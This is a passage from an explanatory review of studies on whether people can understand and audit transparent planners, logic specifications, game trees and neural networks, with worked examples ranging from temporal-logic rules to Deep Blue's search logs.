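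*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result by testing whether a chat program would do better than fixed questions and answers. The 131 participants had to plan a family's afternoon. In a small version of the task, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the evening has room for only one of the last two. A parent who asks how to find time for cooking is told that the match would have to be dropped. The real task had 19 goals with 224 such conflicts between them, and participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points.

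Sixty-five people chose their questions from a menu and got answers in stock sentences. The other 66 could type questions in their own words or click on suggested ones. A language model translated these questions for the explanation software, which worked out the conflicts. The language model then put the results into ordinary English.

| | Chat program | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
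| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The chat users rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but their plans were hardly any better. They also asked fewer questions, partly because the program could turn one question into several queries. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The menu group didn't show this pattern, as it should have if the reason were that diligent people both ask more questions and score higher.

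Fouilhé and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. A fluent summary can make people feel helped even when it leaves out the conflict they needed to know about, which is a reason not to use users' ratings to choose between a chat program and a menu.

### Nobody compared an explanation with the log

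Apart from the six-person trial, the experiments that gave people explanations differ a good deal in what they measured and what people saw for comparison.

| Study | Felt understanding, satisfaction or trust | Performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, rescue maps | Yes | Judging the plan shown | Different sets of map corrections |
| Chen and colleagues, robot routes | Yes | Time only | Seven versions, including no explanation |
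| Krarup and colleagues, warehouse | Yes | No | Both plans without highlighting |
| Singh and colleagues, coffee | Yes | Finding the cause of a failure | Video and snapshots |
| Chen and colleagues, moving balls | Trust only | Judging the plan shown | The plan alone |
| Fouilhé and colleagues, family afternoon | Yes | Finding a better plan | Stock questions and answers |

None of these experiments gave a comparison group the planner's own record of its search. The closest equivalent was the complete list of map differences in the rescue game, which showed the player everything they lacked about the robot's map, but not how the robot had searched it. The experiments therefore did not test whether an explanation works better than the search record for planners, though there are good reasons to expect that it would.

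The experiments also never tested people on a new problem without the explanations. The participants who planned the family's afternoon came closest to steering a planner, but they could consult the explanations throughout. Their scores measure how well people work with help, and someone can use a good explanation without learning anything that applies to the next plan.

The tasks were small, and most participants were paid novices or students with no stake in the plan beyond a bonus. In the rescue game, the researchers chose what the player would be wrong about, and the program had exact copies of both the player's map and the robot's, which a real planner rarely would. The robot's map was also always right, so players could safely accept every correction. An engineer who knows about a flood missing from the planner's data needs to recognize when the planner is wrong. Of these studies, only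 the one with the coffee-making agent tested anything like that skill.

Within those limits, an explanation that supplies the missing fact seems to help people answer the question it addresses. The coffee trial is the best evidence for this, because it had a control group, scored the answers and found a large difference. Testing whether people also come to understand the planner would take a different experiment. One group could study a planner's logs, another its answers to "why not?" questions, and a third only its routes. Everyone would then predict its routes on new maps without help, and look for roads with the wrong cost. Some maps would have to be too large to work through by hand.

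## Readable rules whose consequences people misjudge

A planner's search record can be too long to read, and that may be the only reason people don't learn from it. A one-line rule removes that obstacle, so it is a harder test of the claim that seeing everything about a system is not enough to understand what it will do. Roboticists often write such rules in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold over time, and many recommend it because they consider it readable.

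### A path that obeys the rule and loses

A robot stands at column 1, row 1 of a grid, written (1, 1), and moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. It wins if it reaches a flag at (5, 5) within 30 steps. It loses if it comes within one square, diagonals included, of an opponent who stands still at (3, 3). The designer wants the robot to follow the rule "always stay out of the zone; reach the flag within 30 steps", and writes

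G[0,30] ¬(3 ≤ x ≤ 4 ∧ 2 ≤ y ≤ 4) ∧ F[0,30] (x = 5 ∧ y = 5).

G means "always" and F means "eventually", both from step 0 to step 30. ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and x and y are the robot's column and row. A formula like this, which limits the plans a robot may use, is called a specification. Here are two paths that satisfy it.

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) (1,4) (1,5) (2,5) (3,5) (4,5) (5,5) | Wins at step 8 |
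| (1,1) (1,2) (1,3) (2,3) (2,4) (2,5) (3,5) (4,5) (5,5) | Loses at step 3, next to the opponent |

The designer left column 2 out of the zone, although three of its squares touch the opponent's. Changing the first 3 in the formula to a 2 would fix the mistake.

A reader who knows what the symbols mean can check one path at a time. But a specification is good only if at least one path satisfies it and *every* path that satisfies it wins. Checking a few winning paths can't establish this, because a single losing path that satisfies the specification would refute it. If the robot may also stand still, there are 5³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10²⁰, possible sequences of 30 moves on an open board.

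A reader can avoid the list by comparing the zone with the nine dangerous squares. But the formula doesn't mention the opponent, so the reader has to think of that comparison on their own. There is no general shortcut either. Even in linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language used here, deciding whether one formula follows from another is PSPACE-complete, as planning is.

### Sixty-two people judge specifications

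*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can make this judgment. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who work with formal logic. The game was capture the flag, in which the robot also had to bring the flag home. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person saw 30 specifications, each with a starting position, and decided whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy. They earned money for every correct answer.

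The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33 percent. Half of the specifications in the pool were good, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged 50 percent.

Unfamiliar notation doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not detectably harder either, though all the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

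Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were right more often than not about good ones and wrong more often than not about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the worked example, the path along the edge of the board would have satisfied them.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 who knew these methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Their confidence therefore could not have helped anyone tell which of their approvals to trust.

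The researchers also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 that made relevant claims, three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none involved anyone other than the authors in interpreting the specifications.

### Drawing the paths first

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants played a game with the same winning conditions as the worked example, and the specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Two groups had to draw paths before answering. Approving a specification required three paths that obeyed it and won, while rejecting it required one path that obeyed it and lost. For one group, software refused any path that broke the specification,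 while the other got no feedback. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

The control group scored 62 percent, the group that drew paths without feedback 66 percent, and the group that drew them with feedback 67 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, although both drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

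The drawings help explain why the exercise did so little. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths people drew broke the specification. When a specification was bad, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. So some people understood the specification well enough to draw paths it allowed but didn't find the losing one, and some of those who rejected it may have done so because of a path it didn't allow.

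One participant used a better method: imagining a robot trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would prevent it. If so, the participant only had to check whether the specification also required the robot to reach the goal in time.

The higher scores in this experiment don't show that people had become better at the task, because the two studies offered different answers.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
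|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 20 points | 15 points |

Hurley and colleagues also used different specifications and left out eight people who had given up. Accuracy in their data did not differ significantly between good and bad specifications, so the tendency to approve did not clearly recur.

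### When people misread the symbols

Some of the errors in these experiments may come from not knowing what the symbols mean, rather than from misjudging a rule's consequences. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied misreadings of linear temporal logic, which has no numerical time limits. Two of the team had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then tested students who had taken lectures on the logic and researchers who had used it before.

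| Wrong answers | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating formulas into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into formulas | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of the mistakes involved words that also have an everyday meaning. In this logic, "red until blue" is true only if the blue light eventually comes on. About half of the 2021 students missed this at least once, perhaps because in everyday English a person can wait until the bus comes even if it never does. Translating formulas into English, as Siu and colleagues did, can therefore preserve a misunderstanding.

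Some researchers made a subtler mistake when asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. They wrote that eventually the light is on and then stays off forever, which also allows it to flash any number of times beforehand. They presumably knew what "eventually" meant but assumed it referred to the first time the light came on.

Even so, people can read this kind of logic well for some purposes. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic did very well at reading and writing temporal logic queries about a simulated driver's behavior, though some ignored constraints on what could happen along the way. But these queries search for examples of a behavior, whereas approving a specification requires judging every behavior it allows.

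### Approving faulty checks

Programmers make similar mistakes in a language they use for work. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 2026). Participants saw short functions along with assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's result and reports an error if it is wrong. Participants accepted 74 percent of the good assertions but recognized only 49 percent of the faulty ones, and were equally confident about both.

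One function returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its faulty assertion rebuilt the answer from the first list without removing duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion compared this result with [1, 1] and reported an error. Only 10 percent of the people who saw this assertion realized that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

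People spent an average of 97 seconds on faulty assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught. In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning. When they judged an assertion wrong, they often used an example on which it failed, but usually to confirm a doubt they already had. So someone who never doubts a faulty assertion may never try the example that would reveal the fault.

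Comments explaining the assertions in English didn't improve accuracy. When a comment left out part of what an assertion checked, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. People tended to approve assertions, but for a function that matched parentheses, most recognized the faulty assertion and wrongly rejected the correct one.

An open rule can be more useful to people who look for its failures. In the apartment experiments, seeing the linear model's coefficients often made people worse at correcting its inflated prices. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the odd apartments by looking at the same coefficients and asking where the model would go wrong. One apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced the bathrooms at three times the value of the entire floor area. The researchers note that such weaknesses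 would have been harder to find in a hidden model.

### When a learned rule helps

Reading a rule in full sometimes helps people do something they couldn't do before. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took up Donald Michie's 1988 standard, which requires a program to teach people what it has learned well enough that they do better than people who study only the examples. The researchers used a program that learns definitions written in logic. Participants couldn't work out one of these definitions from examples, but they applied it correctly after reading the program's version.

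The names in a definition also affected how easy it was to understand. Suppose "p1" means "is the father or mother of", and "p" holds between two people if the first has the relation "p1" to someone who has the relation "p1" to the second. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then "p" holds between John and Harry. The reader can work that out step by step, but it is much easier after noticing that "p" means "grandparent".

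Longer rules can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a game about capturing islands, so people couldn't rely on strategies they already knew. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. To win in two moves, the player had to make two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. To win in three, the player had to make one threat, let the opponent block it, and still be able to make the double threat next.

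In the main comparison of 58 people, half saw the explanations during training and half saw only which moves were right. Those who saw the explanations did better on two-move wins, but their performance on three-move wins fell after training. The explanations made no detectable difference on one-move wins.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", a measurable concept related to Michie's human window. To fall within it, a rule must be short enough for people to learn, and applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The two-move rule meets both conditions. The three-move rule is too long to learn, and the one-move rule saves no work.

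The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers used the same experiment to estimate how long a rule people could learn and to test the explanation. Their main comparison included only people with middling scores before training, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The harm from the three-move rule therefore needs independent replication.

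Researchers have since looked for better ways to teach such rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people learned an efficient sorting method better when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to teach people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing tests that rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. Learners given explanations written by language models did no better than those who worked from examples alone, even though other language models had rated such explanations above handcrafted ones. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had started with higher scores.

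### Training, experts and counterexamples

Better training might improve people's poor results on specifications. Siu and colleagues partly agree, noting that courses in formal methods offer little practice in judging specifications by hand. They suggest learning from professions such as auditing, where people look for ways to break rules. The experiment by Hurley and colleagues used a single session, so it can't show what months of practice would do. But if people need training to judge the rules, readability alone is not enough for the untrained users it was supposed to help.

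Another reply is that experts normally validate a specification with software that can prove whether a system satisfies it, not just by reading it. This is a good defense of formal methods, and none of these experiments shows that such proofs are unreliable. But it doesn't support the claim that a specification is safe to use because people can read it. Someone still has to judge whether the specification captures what people want, and Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

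Software can also look for counterexamples. Given the worked formula and the rules of the game, a program could easily find the path through (2, 3). That works because the game has an exact definition of winning. A wish such as "watch out for nearby cyclists" may have no exact definition, and writing one would produce another specification for someone to judge.

A tool can still choose which examples people see. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing them paths that only just satisfy a specification. In the worked example, a path close to the left side of the zone passes right next to the opponent, which is easy to see on a drawing of the board. The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) searches for behavior that one candidate rule allows and another forbids, and the user judges whether it is acceptable. Suppose one candidate rule requires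 a delivery at some point after every pickup. This rule allows a run with two pickups and then one delivery, so if the user rejects that run, the program can discard the rule without the user having to read a formula.

Other tools keep the formula and are meant to make it easier to check. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to write formulas with explanations of their parts, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines. The explanations need testing on people, since comments did not help the programmers judge assertions.

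Counterexamples also can't expose every mistake. Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula and the system it is supposed to check can be wrong in the same way, in which case the system satisfies the formula and the software finds no counterexample.

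## What people find when they inspect a game tree

People can also check a program against their own knowledge of how the world works, which may be missing from both the program and its specification. A game tree gives them plenty to check because it contains the program's predictions of what will happen after each move. A reader can notice an impossible prediction without following the rest of the search.

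### A damaged base that recovers

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, tested game-tree inspection on a program that had learned to play Tug of War, a strategy game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player has a base in the top lane and another in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players pick a lane and buy buildings there, and each building produces one fighting unit per round. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. The units march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has fallen after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

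The program uses three functions that it learned from playing. One ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the state of the game a round later, and the last estimates the chance of winning from a given state. At each decision the program takes its own 20 highest-ranked purchases and the opponent's 10, and predicts the result of every combination, which gives 200 states. From each of those it considers 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the opponent's, so the tree ends in 200 × 15 = 3,000 states. It scores these and works backwards by minimax. The value of a purchase *a* in state *s* is

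min_b max_a′ min_b′ v(T(T(s, a, b), a′, b′)),

where T predicts the next state, v is the estimated chance of winning, a′ is the program's next purchase, and b and b′ are the opponent's. The researchers thought the trained program probably played better than most people with some experience of the game.

Five people who had built the system spent about four hours looking for flaws in its trees, starting from 13 games it had lost. They learned little from the early rounds because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success with decisions just before that estimate suddenly dropped, and with decisions where it varied widely between purchases.

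| What the program predicted | What a reader needs to know to object |
|---|---|
| A badly damaged base has more health a round later | Nothing in the game repairs a base |
| The opponent has two immortals but no building that makes them | Units come only from buildings |
| Different purchases in the top lane change the number of marines in the bottom lane | The lanes don't affect each other |
| The program's base falls in round 26, but it still has a chance of winning in round 27 | The game ends when a base falls |

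They also found two almost identical lines of play with very different forecasts. One forecast had the program winning by destroying the top base, and the other by destroying the bottom base.

Most of these flaws were easy to describe in general terms, so a computer could look for more of them. After someone noticed a tree in which a base gained health, which is impossible, the team wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for the same error, so nobody had to read the rest. The script found the error shortly before the end of four of the six games, and some of the predicted gains exceeded 10 percent.

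Inspection clearly helped the team find flaws in the program. This case doesn't show how reliable inspection is, because there was no comparison group and nobody knows how many flaws the team missed. The team also didn't test whether the errors they found had made the program lose any games.

### One step and 3,000 futures

Lam and colleagues call the tree a "sound certificate" of the decision, but add that a person may find it difficult or impossible to understand fully. A machine could use the tree to confirm that the chosen purchase has the highest minimax value of the 20, given the program's predictions and scores. This is a weaker guarantee than the certificates for routes and plans gave, because the purchase may still be a bad one if those predictions and scores are wrong.

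A reader can check a single step using two neighboring states and a rule of the game. But to explain why the program prefers one marine building and one immortal building to the 19 alternatives, the reader would have to know how thousands of scores combine. In four hours, the team compiled a list of impossible predictions. The study didn't test whether the same people could then explain or predict the program's purchases.

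The steps were easy to check because the researchers described the game to the program in terms people use. Each state lists the health of each base, the buildings, and how many units of each type stand in each quarter of a lane. If the states had been rows of unlabeled numbers, nobody could have seen a base recover. Lam and colleagues name this choice of terms as one of the main reasons their interface worked.

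Some flaws don't appear in any step of the tree. The program may have tens of thousands of possible purchases and examine only 20, so if the ranking function discards the best one, the tree won't show it. Someone could also approve every prediction in the tree and miss a problem with minimax. The two players buy at the same time, but minimax assumes that the opponent sees each purchase before answering it. In rock-paper-scissors, that assumption would make every choice look like a loss. Lam and colleagues reason that the program would play perfectly if its predictions and scores were perfect, but this doesn't follow in a game with simultaneous moves.

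### Players who hadn't built the program

People without training in artificial intelligence have had a harder time. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of the same program with students who knew strategy games but had taken no classes in artificial intelligence. In the second study, with 22 people, some saw the tree and others saw only the value of each possible purchase.

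People who saw only values reported four problems, all of them disagreements about strategy, such as the program's failure to spend its money. People who saw the tree reported nine, some about specific predictions: "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." Thirteen reports are too few to establish much, but the difference makes sense. A reader who sees only that a purchase is worth 0.8 can doubt the number but has no prediction to check against the game.

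Several people in the first study were also certain that they had seen the program's long-term plan in the tree, although the program looked only two rounds ahead. In the second study, 10 of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived never opened or rearranged any part of the tree. They only moved around it and zoomed, so they could find only what the designers had chosen to show at the start.

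In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment to test whether a fixed procedure would help people find flaws. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed for discussing training exercises. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in artificial intelligence. Everyone watched a game that the program was going to lose, and looked for flaws in the same parts of its trees at two decisions. Those parts contained ten bugs known to the researchers.

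The review group had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the others could search however they liked. For each problem, the review group wrote down what was wrong, why they thought it had happened and what they would change. They could also label the problem.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
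| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

The review helped with all ten bugs, and people who used it found about three times as large a share of the bugs as people who did not. Khanna and colleagues say that it made people almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The review group also spent longer on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

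Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the bugs. These should have been easier to find because the researchers had cut the trees down to the parts that contained bugs and had exaggerated some bugs that people in a pilot study rarely noticed. But each session lasted only two hours, including a long tutorial. The researchers also deliberately didn't define a "problem", so some of the reports they counted as wrong may have been reasonable complaints about strategy.

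In AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), team member Alan Fern says the interface lets people who aren't experts in artificial intelligence spot violations of common sense. It does, but the 8 percent in the group without the review suggests that they spot few without a method. Fern also stresses the importance of a structured process.

Some of the bug reports pointed out wrong counts. One participant noted that the map showed only six marines when there should have been nine. People whose labels referred to counting, to the game or to the program's reasoning tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and better players may have chosen better labels, but it fits the earlier finding that the productive checks were small and followed a definite rule.

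Finding a bug is different from knowing what the program will do. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same university, measured how well people could describe an agent's workings and how well they could predict its moves. The 69 participants, who had no background in artificial intelligence, watched two agents play a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half saw explanations that the designers had revised to suit a wider range of users. These people described the agent's workings better than the others did, but the revisions appear to have made their predictions of its moves worse.

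### A tree built from random games

The Tug of War tree has the same shape at every decision. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which is widely used in games and planning, produces a lopsided tree because it spends more time on moves that have done well so far. It repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards. At each position, take the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus for having been tried less often.
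2. On reaching a position with an untried move, add that move to the tree.
3. Finish the game with random moves, or get an estimate of the result from a trained network.
4. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.

When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often. In the standard version, the sum in step 1 is

average result + c √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried this move, and c sets how much it explores. Here is a position with two moves after 100 simulated games, with c = 1.

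| Move | Games | Wins | Average | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.277 | 0.877 |
| Y | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.339 | 0.889 |

The program sometimes tries a move with a worse record because it hasn't tested that move enough. The final visit count doesn't separate these visits from those made because a move looked good. The averages are also hard to interpret. An average from five random games may be mostly luck, and every average in the upper part of the tree combines good continuations with bad ones that the program tried and dropped.

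*Explainable search* is a small field that tries to explain a program's moves using such records. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) think that the tree provides little information, and that most of it is hard to put into human terms. They therefore also use statistics that some versions of the search already collect, and fill in sentence templates from them. Their program works with Ludii, a system that contains over 1,400 games.

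One example comes from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. The program had 221 moves available and chose one with an estimated 55 percent chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates, the highest being 100 percent. According to the explanation, the program didn't choose that move because it did slightly worse on a second statistic, which covers all the simulated games in which a player makes the move at any later point.

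That seems to be an accurate account of the rule, but it leaves out what the user most needs to know: whether the move with 100 percent actually wins. It probably doesn't, because the program used 1,111 of its 4,671 simulations on its chosen move, which left an average of about 16 for each of the others, and a short run of lucky games could easily produce a perfect score. Yet the explanation describes 89 of the moves as a "highly likely win" and, a few lines later, contradicts this by calling the position balanced.

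The explanations are much better when the search has proved a result. In a Connect Four position, the same program reports that its move leads to a proven win in two turns and gives the most probable continuation, which a player can check on the board. Kowalski and colleagues haven't tested either kind of explanation on users.

### Language models that answer from the tree

Language models can make these statistics read like an ordinary answer. Earlier systems for explaining Monte Carlo tree search translated a user's question into a logical formula, evaluated it against the tree, and used a language model to put the result into words. Experts had to prepare the formulas and variables for each new task. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) instead used the language model Llama 3.3 to interpret the question and write the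 answer directly from the recorded tree.

The test task is FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it and often slides in a direction it didn't choose. The language model identifies the state and action a question is about, and a separate set of rules checks whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the relevant point, much as the road planner may need a new search to answer "why not A?". This helps because Monte Carlo tree search runs few simulations of actions that looked unpromising, and users are likely to ask about those actions.

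Lu and colleagues tried the system on 21 questions they had written. The language model identified the right action in 15. To see whether the answers were faithful to the search, the researchers checked whether each one mentioned the agent's choice, the risks and the action in the question. Fifteen answers passed every check.

An answer can mention all the right things and still get them wrong. In the sample answer that Lu and colleagues print, the agent goes left, and the reasons given for rejecting down include its high risk, 34.1 percent. The same answer later gives the risk as 78.4 percent for down and 58.4 percent for left. If 34.1 percent were correct, down would have been safer than left, and its risk would be no reason to reject it. The answer also leaves out going up. A keyword check would miss the contradiction because the answer names the agent's choice and includes risk figures.

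A program could catch a wrong number in the answer by comparing every number with the recorded tree. Checking that the stated reason decided the choice is harder. The sample has a passage on "risk avoidance", but the standard search doesn't weigh risk separately. Falling into a hole only lowers an action's average result. The researchers could test the narrator by changing the record so that the search rule picks a different action, then seeing whether the answer changes to match. They could also change a figure that the rule doesn't use and see whether the stated reason stays the same.

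Lu and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and say a detailed user study is still needed. Their results show that a language model can often find the relevant part of a tree, but they don't yet give users grounds for trusting what it writes about that part.

### Deep Blue's forty-fourth move

People can also see reasons for a move that had none. On May 3, 1997, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, was winning the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. The computer's 44th move, rook to d1, lost immediately. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* reports the statistician Nate Silver's view that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good", as if the machine had seen further ahead than any human could.

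Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave the radio producer Stephanie Foo a simpler explanation (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, 2014). He said the computer had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a random one at the last second. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt at first dismissed the idea that Deep Blue had played a random move. He accepted it after another member quoted a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped design the machine. According to Hsu, Deep Blue was supposed to move its rook to f5, and a colleague fixed the bug that night. A smaller version of the machine had already lost a pawn to the same bug in a training match.

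The bug is well attested, but its effect on Kasparov isn't. Mig Greengard, who spoke for Kasparov, told Foo that Kasparov called the story ridiculous and said the move had no influence on his later play. The correction to the observers' interpretation also rests on the designers' word, since none of these accounts prints the computer's log for move 44.

A log does bear on a dispute about the second game, which Kasparov lost. On move 37 he expected Deep Blue to play its queen to b6, and when it moved a bishop to e4 instead, he suspected human help. Hyatt prints the log for that move:

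| Search depth | Time | Best move so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 seconds | Queen to b6 (53) |
| 10 | 33 seconds | Queen to b6 (55) |
| 11 | 182 seconds | Bishop to e4 (37), after queen to b6 fell to 32 |

The queen move scored highest until the search went one level deeper and the move's score fell. This record can be explained without human intervention. IBM could have altered it, and according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the company delayed releasing the logs until after it had decommissioned the machine. But Hyatt also ran the position through his own program, Crafty, which also ranked the queen move first before switching to the bishop. Together, the log and the rerun are strong evidence that an ordinary search produced the bishop move.

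In both cases, the question was whether the move on the board came from Deep Blue's search. A record of the search is the right evidence for that, and answering the question did not require anyone to understand Deep Blue's chess.

### Open trees and unexplained scores

Modern chess programs such as Stockfish score positions with a neural network. Anyone can follow the search to the end of a branch, but they find only a number there. Participants in the Tug of War studies had the same problem, and one asked, "Where does the % come from?"

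Dodge and colleagues compare these scores to axioms. Minimax derives the value of every move from them, and a reader can check the derivation, but nothing in the tree justifies the scores themselves. Some participants accepted the scores and explained the program's choices by pointing to the higher number. Two participants with a lot of strategy game experience were especially critical because they could see better purchases than the ones the program favored.

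A reader can still test a score indirectly by finding almost identical states with opposite forecasts, as the Tug of War team did. Such a pair shows that at least one of the scores is wrong, but it doesn't explain how the network produced either. The method also works only if a person can recognize the states as almost identical. Lam and colleagues warn that this may not always be possible, because some programs search through states in a representation they have learned, with no meaning fixed in advance. Even if every number in such a program's tree were visible, a reader wouldn't notice a base recovering its health, because nothing in the record would identify it as a base.

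## What changes when the procedure is read out of a neural network

Anyone who has a trained neural network's files can inspect it as fully as an endgame table. They can read all of its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. But nobody decided what most of these numbers mean, whereas the designers of Tug of War decided which number was a base's health.

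Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by looking for *features*, which are patterns of activation that stand for something, and *circuits*, which are the connections through which some features produce others. Suppose one unit in a chess network computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are always 0 or 1. The result is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. This describes the unit exactly but doesn't explain what it is for. If researchers discover that x is 1 when White has a rook on column a, and that y is 1 when the black king is on column a, they can name the unit a detector for a rook and king sharing that column. If the name is right, forcing the unit to 1 should make the rest of the network respond as if the rook and king were both on that column.

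### If the research succeeded completely

The endgame tables and search logs suggest an argument about where this research could lead.

1. Suppose researchers succeed completely and extract an exact algorithm for a network's choices, with every step readable.
2. People can fail to understand the choices of an exact, readable algorithm.
3. So reading out the algorithm, even perfectly, may not be enough for people to understand the network's choices.

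The conclusion follows, and the endgame tables establish the second step. But we can't infer from that step how often people would fail. If most networks contained something like the road planner, the argument would hardly matter. Researchers are also far from achieving the first step, and partial results may help or mislead people in ways that a perfect one wouldn't. Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that interpretability researchers should be trying to produce an exact algorithm.

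### A chip with every wire on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to use a complete record of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, to understand how it worked. Engineers already understood the chip. Another team had photographed it and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes for every second of chip time, including the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

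Jonas and Kording analyzed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. In one test, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some others stopped only one game. These transistors belong to simple components, such as circuits for adding numbers, and have nothing in particular to do with any one game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the test that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five that the paper shows was directly related to brightness.

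Engineering students learn a much better account of the chip. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers stored in two registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The neuroscience methods didn't recover this hierarchy. The experiment shows that people can have a full record of an understandable chip, know which parts matter to the result, and still miss the ideas that organize the chip.

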